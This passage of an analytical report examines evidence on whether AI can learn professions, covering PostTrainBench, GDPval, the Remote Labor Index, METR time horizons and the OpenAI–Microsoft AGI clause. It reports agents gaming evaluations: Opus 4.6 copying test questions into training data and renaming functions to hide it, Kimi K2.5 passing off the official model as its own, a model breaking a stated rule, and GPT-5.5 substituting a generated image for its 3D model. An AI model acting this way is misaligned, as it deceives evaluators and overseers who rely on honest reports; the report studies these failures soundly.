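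The average for version 1.2 also hides large differences between tests:

| Target test | Base model | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 3.3 | 25.3 | 21.0 | 53.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 13.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 41.9 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 13.4 | 53.9 | 43.1 | 52.7 |
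| Creative writing (Arena Hard) | 3.4 | 93.7 | 89.3 | 86.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 77.4 |

Fable 5.1 beat the official model on three of the six tests with ten hours on a single processor, whereas official training can take thousands of processor hours. But the official model has to handle every kind of task, while the agent trains a separate model for each test. Rank and colleagues point out that ten hours of training for one test produces a more specialised model. PostTrainBench scores each model only on its target test, so a model could lose nearly all its other abilities without lowering its score.

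Part of the improvement also comes from teaching the small model to answer in the right format, since base models often fail by using the wrong one. In the March version, showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average score from 7.5% to 18.1%, an increase about two-thirds as large as the one Opus 4.6 achieved. The later scores are too high for formatting alone to explain.

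*MMPostTrainBench* (2026) extends the idea to models that handle more than text. It gives the agent eight processors and 24 hours for each attempt, and withholds the final questions and answers.

### What a human adviser adds

Even without help during a run, the agents depend on choices that people make well. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,338 runs of PostTrainBench and distinguishes an agent's *strategy*, such as the type of training and the source of the data, from its *execution*, which includes fixing errors and adjusting settings. Agents changed strategy between one training run and the next in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%).

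The initial training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started by fine-tuning all the weights, while Codex usually trained a small set of added weights. Both then spent their time refining that method, even on competition mathematics, where the results stayed close to zero.

Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its mistakes. On three tests with one base model, these additions increased the share of the gap it closed from 48.6% to 75.1%. In the exchanges they analysed, Claude accepted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 about strategy.

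Then a person stepped in halfway through a run and told the agent to switch to a different strategy. This one instruction raised the final score by up to 17.44 points compared with letting the agent continue from the same point with the same remaining time. The agent could carry out the new strategy but had not switched to it on its own, much as a trainee adviser might polish a hopeless argument for weeks until her supervisor redirects her.

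These results may not apply to the newest models. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave more erratic results or trained on test questions.

### Models that learn to train models

When Fable 5.1 trains Qwen3-4B, Fable's own weights don't change, so it finishes the ten hours with no more lasting skill than it had at the start. Two teams have tried to turn experience of this work into lasting skill.

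Gao and colleagues built an automatic pipeline that searches for datasets in research papers and on an evaluation platform, then turns the datasets into training exercises. It found 547 candidates and kept 281. Stronger models worked through the exercises, and the team fine-tuned smaller models on records of the best attempts. One of the smaller models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved from 13.08 to 29.95 on PostTrainBench, level with GLM-5.2, a much larger model.

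Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-5.3, a leading open model, on 350 records of complete experiments. Its score on version 1.2 rose from 36.56 to 48.24, and it improved on all six tests. The improvement on HumanEval is less convincing than the others because the training data included material related to that test.

Both results show that fine-tuning can give a model a lasting improvement in a complex technical job. They don't show a model improving itself unaided, because people designed the exercises, chose the records and ran the training. Gao and colleagues state that they have not used their trained models to produce better successors. Both teams measured success with PostTrainBench, which can't show whether the fine-tuned agents became worse at law or medicine.

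### Fields that give no verdict

Every training loop described so far ends with a check that a computer can do, such as whether a chess position is checkmate, whether a program passes its tests, or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Much professional work has no such check. Two good lawyers may disagree about a clause, and the effects of a manager's reorganisation may take years to appear. If a model practises on such work without a reliable check, its updates can reinforce its own mistakes.

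Late feedback is a problem even when it is correct. Ilya Sutskever explained to Patel that the simplest kind of reinforcement learning uses one final score to train every step, so the model learns nothing until the attempt is over. He expects developers to make more use of a *value function*, which estimates during the attempt whether things are going well. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows she has made a mistake before the game ends. He thinks a value function would speed up learning but would not make possible anything that couldn't be done without it.

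A single score can also reward bad steps. Zheng and colleagues kept only successful experiments, those that had closed more than half of the gap to the official model, and had GLM-5.3 judge the individual decisions in them. It found faults in 7.58% of them.

Developers have proposed several substitutes for a clear verdict. One is a *grader*, a second model (or another copy of the same one) that judges the work. The experiment with GLM-5.3 is some evidence that this helps, because the model was in effect marking material for its own training. Each decision received three assessments, and the majority counted. Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to learn from:

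| What GLM-5.3 learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything in the successful experiments | 45.61 |
| Everything except steps where a tool reported an error | 45.12 |
| Steps that seemed most important to success | 43.21 |
| Decisions that GLM-5.3 judged to be sound | 48.24 |

The grader's judgement was a better guide than automatic error messages. However, the grader chose among experiments that had already passed an objective test, so the result doesn't show that a grader can replace one. Graders can also be inconsistent. Gao and colleagues discarded exercises in which a model's repeated judgements of the same work varied too much.

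A *rubric* lists what a good answer must contain, which makes a grader's task more definite. Gao and colleagues used one to reject experiments that followed known bad practices, such as repeatedly changing the settings without looking at what had gone wrong. With the rubric alone, the fine-tuned model scored 30.66 on a shorter version of PostTrainBench. It scored 26.13 when they selected experiments only for good results, and 53.29 when they used both filters. The comparison covers just 12 combinations of base model and test, but the difference is large, which suggests that rubrics work best alongside a real measure of success.

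HealthBench, which grades health advice against rubrics, shows how a rubric score can mislead. Fable 5.1's small model slightly outscored the official one on HealthBench. But Gao and colleagues found that agents often make large gains on HealthBench and Arena Hard by training the small model to imitate a larger one's answers, which they call a relatively simple strategy. Imitation can teach the small model what the larger one knows, but it can't uncover the larger model's mistakes. Rubrics also reflect what their writers consider good advice, not whether patients recovered.

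A third substitute is a *simulated client*. One model could play a taxpayer who works from home but mentions it only if asked, and the trainee would earn a reward for finding out. This gives quick feedback on questioning clients, a skill that documents alone can't test. But the simulation is only as good as its author's idea of how clients behave, and a trainee could become expert at questioning other models and still miss what a nervous human leaves out.

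Any imperfect check also gives a model an opportunity to cheat. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the March version and also the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. It put test questions into its training data and in one case renamed the functions in them, which made the copying harder to detect. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that the rules forbade it to generate data with OpenAI's models, but did so several hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context. Kimi K2.5 abandoned training and submitted the official model as its own work. Rank and colleagues had told the agents the rules and used a separate model to check the runs for violations. A firm that let a model train itself on legal advice would need a similar check, which would be harder to build.

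### Sutton and Javed against training in advance

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, thinks that training a model and then freezing it is the wrong approach. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and they make their case in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system whose weights never change while it works.

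Their main argument is the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, not least because it contains many other minds. Any agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. An approximation that suits one part of the world will be wrong in another, so the agent has to keep adjusting to the part it is in.

The opposing view is that laboratories can train models in every valuable specialism in advance. Sutskever says he has heard that all the companies have teams that produce new practice environments. The number of professions is limited, so a laboratory could in principle cover them all.

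Javed replies that people remain the bottleneck, because engineers at the AI companies still have to make the data. His example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how to do this before they could create suitable training data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them. His interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies successfully train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator.

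Sutton is blunter and calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that a simulation is a small world that somebody wrote, and that no such program can supply what is going on in another person's mind. This counts directly against simulated clients, but it proves less than he suggests, because pilots learn from flight simulators that also leave out most of the world.

PostTrainBench weakens Javed's question about the holiday. Agents now find data, write more, and train a model for ten hours with no engineer present, and Gao and colleagues' pipeline builds the exercises automatically. But the agents rely on datasets and papers that people produced and on tests that people supply. They could probably prepare a model for a field with a large published literature. A tax code that came into force last week has no literature, and the tax office's unwritten habits will appear only in the cases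 that advisers handle.

Sutton and Javed's alternative is still mostly a plan. They are aiming for a system with a trillion parameters (weights) that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. His paper with Dohare gives evidence about plasticity, which is a different problem, so his claim about forgetting still needs to be demonstrated in a large model.

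The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sutton expects people to copy an experienced agent and let it keep learning, rather than start every robot from nothing. A laboratory could likewise train a model in many professions and then let it learn on the job. They disagree about whether learning on the job is essential. For fields that change or have hidden rules, Sutton and Javed have the better argument, because if the model doesn't learn from new cases, its developers must.

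### What would count as an AI teaching itself

The systems differ in how much of the loop they carry out:

| System | Who sets the problems | What checks the attempts | Whose weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The system, by playing itself | The rules of the game | Its own |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter | Its own |
| SEAL | People, though the model writes its own study notes | Questions with known answers | Its own |
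| Agents in PostTrainBench | People choose the goal, and the agent chooses the data | A test that people wrote | Another model's |
| GLM-5.3 in Zheng and colleagues' experiment | People and automated pipelines | Test scores and GLM-5.3's own judgements | Its own, in training that people ran |

Requiring a machine to do all of this alone would be unreasonable. People say a graduate taught herself a subject if she learned it from books and practice, even though others wrote the tax code, provided her first clients and marked her exam. A fair standard would allow an AI the published material, ordinary cases and supervisor's corrections that a trainee normally gets. The AI would have to decide what to practise, recognise which of its methods were failing, and make lasting improvements from the corrections without losing its other skills.

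By this standard, a laboratory that hires tax experts to build a practice environment has taught the model, however good the model becomes. The result would count towards a performance definition of AGI but not towards a learning definition. An agent that fine-tuned a copy of itself overnight on the day's corrected returns would count as teaching itself, even though Sutton would prefer it to learn during the day. AlphaZero and Absolute Zero come closest to learning independently, but only on tasks where a computer can judge the result. The agents in PostTrainBench have most of the engineering skill that such overnight training requires, but they have used it to train small models for a known test.

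## Tests and field reports of professional work

Three well-known tests of AI give models tasks that professionals have also done and compare the results. The tests measure parts of specialist competence, so they are good evidence under a performance definition of AGI. Because they don't examine how a model learned to do the work, it is harder to tell what they show about its ability to learn a profession.

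### GDPval and single pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can produce one finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a design drawing. It covers 44 occupations done mostly on a computer, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, and a typical task takes a specialist about seven hours.

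For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and the human expert, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. They may sometimes have guessed which was the model's, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

In the first results, from 2025, the graders rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1 as good as the expert's or better. GPT-5 reached 39% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. OpenAI's models had been improving at a roughly steady rate, so these figures probably understate what newer models can do.

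Work that loses a comparison with an expert's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost. The reviewers judged about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, 23% better than the human's after all, and the rest usable but weaker. If the same proportions apply to all of GPT-5's losses, about 18% of its total output was unfit for use (29% of 61%) and the other 82% was usable. GPT-5 therefore scores 39% if its work has to match an expert's and 82% if it only has to be good enough. About 3% of the losing work, or roughly one in 55 of all the pieces GPT-5 produced, was catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

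Someone has to find those failures, which takes time. The experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt, while GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to produce one. On speed alone, GPT-5 was 90 times faster. But suppose that an expert asks GPT-5 once, checks the result, and does the task herself if the result is worse than an expert's. Her expected time is

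4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which saves her only 11%. With GPT-4o, she would have finished sooner by ignoring the model. The calculation also assumes that she is already a specialist, since a beginner could not have done the checking.

GDPval excludes work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, private data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Its instructions also include everything the model needs to know, so it can't test whether a model would find out, for example, that a tax client works from home if she forgot to mention it. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem.

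### The Remote Labor Index and whole projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead test AI systems on complete freelance jobs. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the Upwork website, who supplied the client's brief and files and the work they had delivered. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, video games, animation and audio editing. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100.

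Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI's work is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5%. Across all the agents, about 46% of the submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files, with some overlap. Agents delivered videos far shorter than requested, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

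The rate has since risen sharply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or nearly one project in six, for Claude Fable 5. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the increase comes from better conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a $30 limit per project in the original tests. In the new ones, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and 24 hours on a project, with more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The new tests give a fair idea of what a company could get from the model today, but they are a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved between 2025 and 2026.

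The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge until it passed the right overall share of older models' projects, then had it judge newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of a picture of its own 3D model, which was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the substitution.

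Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with a client, working in a team, or waiting to see whether something works. These activities make up much of a tax adviser's work.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs for the task, regardless of how long the model takes.

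METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

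Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. In the original measurements, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next round of measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found models weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design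 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

The horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, although neither model had changed (METR, 2026). The kind of work makes an even larger difference. METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. If that ratio still held, a model with a horizon of 16 hours in software would have one of 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer use.

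*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses the public data for 228 of METR's tasks. It finds that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. This supports using the measure for software but doesn't show that human time is a good guide to difficulty in other fields.

### From 50% to 80% reliability

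Few clients would hire an adviser who fails half the time, so METR also reports the length of task at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. In February 2026, its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same suite were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was therefore about 14 times as long as the 80% horizon. For GPT-4, it was roughly six times as long, with horizons of about 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%.

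A simple form of METR's curve shows what happens between and beyond these points:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply that b is about 0.53, which gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
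|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% |

The 50% and 80% rows are METR's estimates, but the 90% row is an extrapolation. Professional work may require a success rate far above 90%. METR does not publish a horizon for 99%, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

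The gap between the two horizons is uncertain. METR made these estimates before it corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. In an article about the correction, METR (2026) says that most other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones. The true ratio for Opus 4.6 may therefore be smaller than 14.

Length alone does not seem to determine how hard a task is for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of a task, so that models fail more on long tasks simply because there are more opportunities for a mistake. Every model's 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap for Opus 4.6 is much wider, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for it and some long ones easy. METR found something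 similar with GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If a model's mistakes were random, the user could run it several times and compare the answers. But repeating the attempt won't help with a kind of case it always fails at, so the user has to know which cases to handle herself.

### Why the tests disagree

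GPT-5 took all three tests in 2025, with very different results:

| Test | GPT-5's result | Tasks | Information supplied | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 39% | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files from 44 occupations | Full instructions and reference files | As good as an expert's work, or better |
| Remote Labor Index | 1.7% | Mostly design, video, audio, architecture and other media work | A client's brief and files | As good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
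| METR's original suite | About 2 hours 17 minutes | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Self-contained instructions | Passes a mostly automatic check half the time |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference between 39% and 1.7%. An AI can do many GDPval tasks largely by writing text or code, but many Remote Labor Index tasks require it to look at a 3D model or listen to a recording to find its own mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to difficulty with these checks. AI models did well on the Index's simpler tasks with text, data and sound. Neither score gives the rate for professional work in general, because nobody has drawn a representative sample of that work.

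The time a task takes a person is not always a good guide to whether a model can do it. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and METR's method assumes that longer tasks are harder. But on the Remote Labor Index, models' success didn't fall as the human time rose. The Center for AI Safety notes that models can't yet transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's note on limits cites a similar result from freelance programming, where OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a task and a model's success. So a software horizon of 16 hours isn't evidence that a model can do two days of work in any profession.

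The tests also differ in how much context they give the model. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours, because both the model and the human testers start without knowing the project. Someone who already worked on it would be faster. GDPval supplies the context, whereas in an ordinary office an adviser has to find out for herself which earlier letter or unwritten habit matters.

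The results are also hard to combine because tests differ in how much error they tolerate. Suppose a job has five steps, all of which must be right, and a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the whole job about a third of the time. If the chance is 50% at each step, it will complete the job about 3% of the time. The same model would therefore score much higher on a test of single steps than on a test of whole jobs, even if both tests covered the same subject matter.

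Tax advice consists mostly of text and numbers, like the tasks in GDPval. But clients expect complete jobs, as in the Remote Labor Index, and a much lower error rate than any of the three tests requires. Good evidence that an AI can give tax advice would therefore have to come from tax work itself.

### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work in a specialist field more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to write a paper on each. The researchers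 who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agent did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable version. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

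The research was much worse. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both scores meant rejection. In each case the agent had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, and discarded them after small, weak experiments. For the paper on personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. For the other, it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

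The agent also received repeated warnings. In about 15 rounds of self-review, a separate copy of the model never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. The agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It finished with less than half of its budget for model use spent.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been biased against a different approach. Two questions are also a small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the failures recurred. They also published the reviews for others to check.

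The rejections show that the agent fell short of specialist competence in research, though it had reached a high standard in the engineering that research requires. They don't place it below the graduate baseline, because few graduates could write a publishable paper in an unfamiliar field in six days, and the original authors spent months on theirs.

### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies have started to report how their own researchers use such agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

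Over about six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 35% successfully without help. Needing help is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which requires human direction, and human interns get help too.

OpenAI used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded. The Center for AI Safety's experience with its automated judge is a reason to treat such verdicts carefully. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which should make the verdicts more accurate but probably excludes the tasks that depend most on judgement.

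In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and it has found that models do worse on messier ones. But OpenAI reports that its researchers now give agents more complex work than before, which makes the comparison over time less reliable. If researchers choose harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate could stay flat even though the agents are getting better.

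Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI. Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for researchers. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

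These tests and field reports show that AI can contribute a great deal to a specialist's work. They are weaker evidence that AI can take over the specialist's job, because the person who corrects the agent in the fourth hour of a task may be supplying the expertise.

### A shop run by an AI

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, say in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they want to understand how AI models behave in situations they expect to become common. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that they gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

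Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a boutique in which an AI called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

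When the shop had made only about $2,000 in sales, Backlund said that Luna could do each of the tasks of running a shop but might lack something more strategic. Those sales could hardly have covered rent and staff in San Francisco. But new shops run by people often lose money at first too, and Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The accounts from the first weeks therefore can't show whether Luna would do better or worse than a graduate with the same money and no retail experience.

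Still, the shop tests what the three benchmarks leave out. Luna has to deal with employees and customers, and a bad order one week leaves less money for the next. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has extended the idea to cafés, where a lead agent directs several others. If the company kept detailed records for a year or two, it could find out whether its agents stop repeating their mistakes.

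### What good work implies about learning

Good specialist work can come from a general ability to learn or from training on that specialism. Probability theory gives a way to say how much a good result should change one's mind:

new odds = old odds × P(good work | can learn new fields) / P(good work | cannot)

The odds measure how likely it is that the system can learn a field it was not trained on. The fraction compares the probability of good work from a system with that ability to the probability from a system without it.

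Suppose that 90% of systems able to learn new fields would prepare good tax returns, and that 80% of other systems would too, because their developers had trained them heavily on tax. The fraction is then 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and someone who started with even odds should be 53% confident that the system can learn new fields. If the returns were instead for a new tax code that no developer had trained a model on, and only 10% of the other systems could prepare them, the fraction would be 9 and her confidence should rise to 90%. These invented percentages show why the same quality of work can be strong evidence in one field and almost none in another.

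In software, the way AI developers train their models is a very plausible explanation. The half-life paper notes that a computer could score all of METR's original tasks, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. METR's November update found models stronger at coding than at tasks that need judgement. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues show the same division within one project. The agent was good at engineering, which developers can easily turn into practice tasks, but poor at deciding which ideas deserved more work.

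Mazeika and colleagues make the best case for a stronger conclusion. A calculator automated the work of human calculators but couldn't do their next jobs. They argue that an AI able to do *all* current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills, and could therefore take on new jobs as they arose. Breadth is some evidence of general ability, because it is easier to believe that developers drilled a model in one profession than in hundreds. Also, 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are private, so a model is unlikely to have practised on them.

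Much of the argument depends on the words "without overfitting", though. Keeping projects private doesn't prevent developers from training a model on thousands of other floor plans and animated advertisements. If they did the same for every kind of remote work, the model could score 100% and still fail at a new kind, as the imagined tax system did after the reform. Current results, at 15.8%, are also far from the breadth the argument requires.

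In all three tests, the model also starts each task without any experience of the previous ones. A specialist's value comes partly from the hundreds of cases she has already handled for the same firm or clients. The tests can't measure whether a model would improve with such experience, which is the ability Patel considers missing.

Measuring on-the-job learning would require following one system in one job for weeks or months, counting the corrections it needed per case, and comparing it with a copy that had no memory of earlier cases, as Asawa and colleagues did over shorter series of tasks. The reports from companies don't allow such a comparison. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but new models became available during those months, so the increase doesn't show that any one agent learned its job.

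Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that each spent six days on a single project with regular criticism, which is closer to a traineeship than anything in the three benchmarks. The criticism changed how the agents described their results much more than how they did their research.

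## Declarations, contracts and expert surveys

Companies and journalists use the word AGI in agreements and announcements without waiting for tests of whether a machine can learn a profession. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the word.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Under the resulting arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

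OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That is too loose for a contract, because it doesn't specify how to count work or which people the system has to outperform. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

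A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly added a profit test. The contract is not public, but The Information described it in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as a condition on top of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work.

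If profit was the only condition, a system with a single very lucrative skill could have counted as AGI. If profit was an additional condition, that system would have failed the test, but so would one that could do most human work but earned too little from it. Either way, a system could gain or lose AGI status without changing. For example, if a rival sold an equally good model for half the price, OpenAI's model could earn less and might no longer count as AGI. Like the charter's definition, the reported test also doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skills.

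In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the companies had changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement didn't define AGI, name the panel's members or explain how they would examine a model. On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed (Microsoft, 2026).

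Two months later they changed the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April, and Microsoft published almost the same text. Neither mentioned AGI. The main differences are these:

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
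| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported this reading in September. Reporters asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

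Over the years the companies relied first on OpenAI's own judgement, then on a sum of money, then on a panel, and finally on calendar dates, which anyone can check. This doesn't mean that AGI can't be defined, because a contract needs a definition that neither side can exploit when billions of dollars depend on it, while researchers can work with one that is easier to exploit. Even with a panel, the charter's definition would have allowed a system that couldn't learn a new profession to count as AGI.

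### The claim in Nature

The most careful published argument that AGI already exists is a February 2026 comment in Nature by four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, they look for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each). They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, and they don't require a humanlike way of thinking.

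They sort the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

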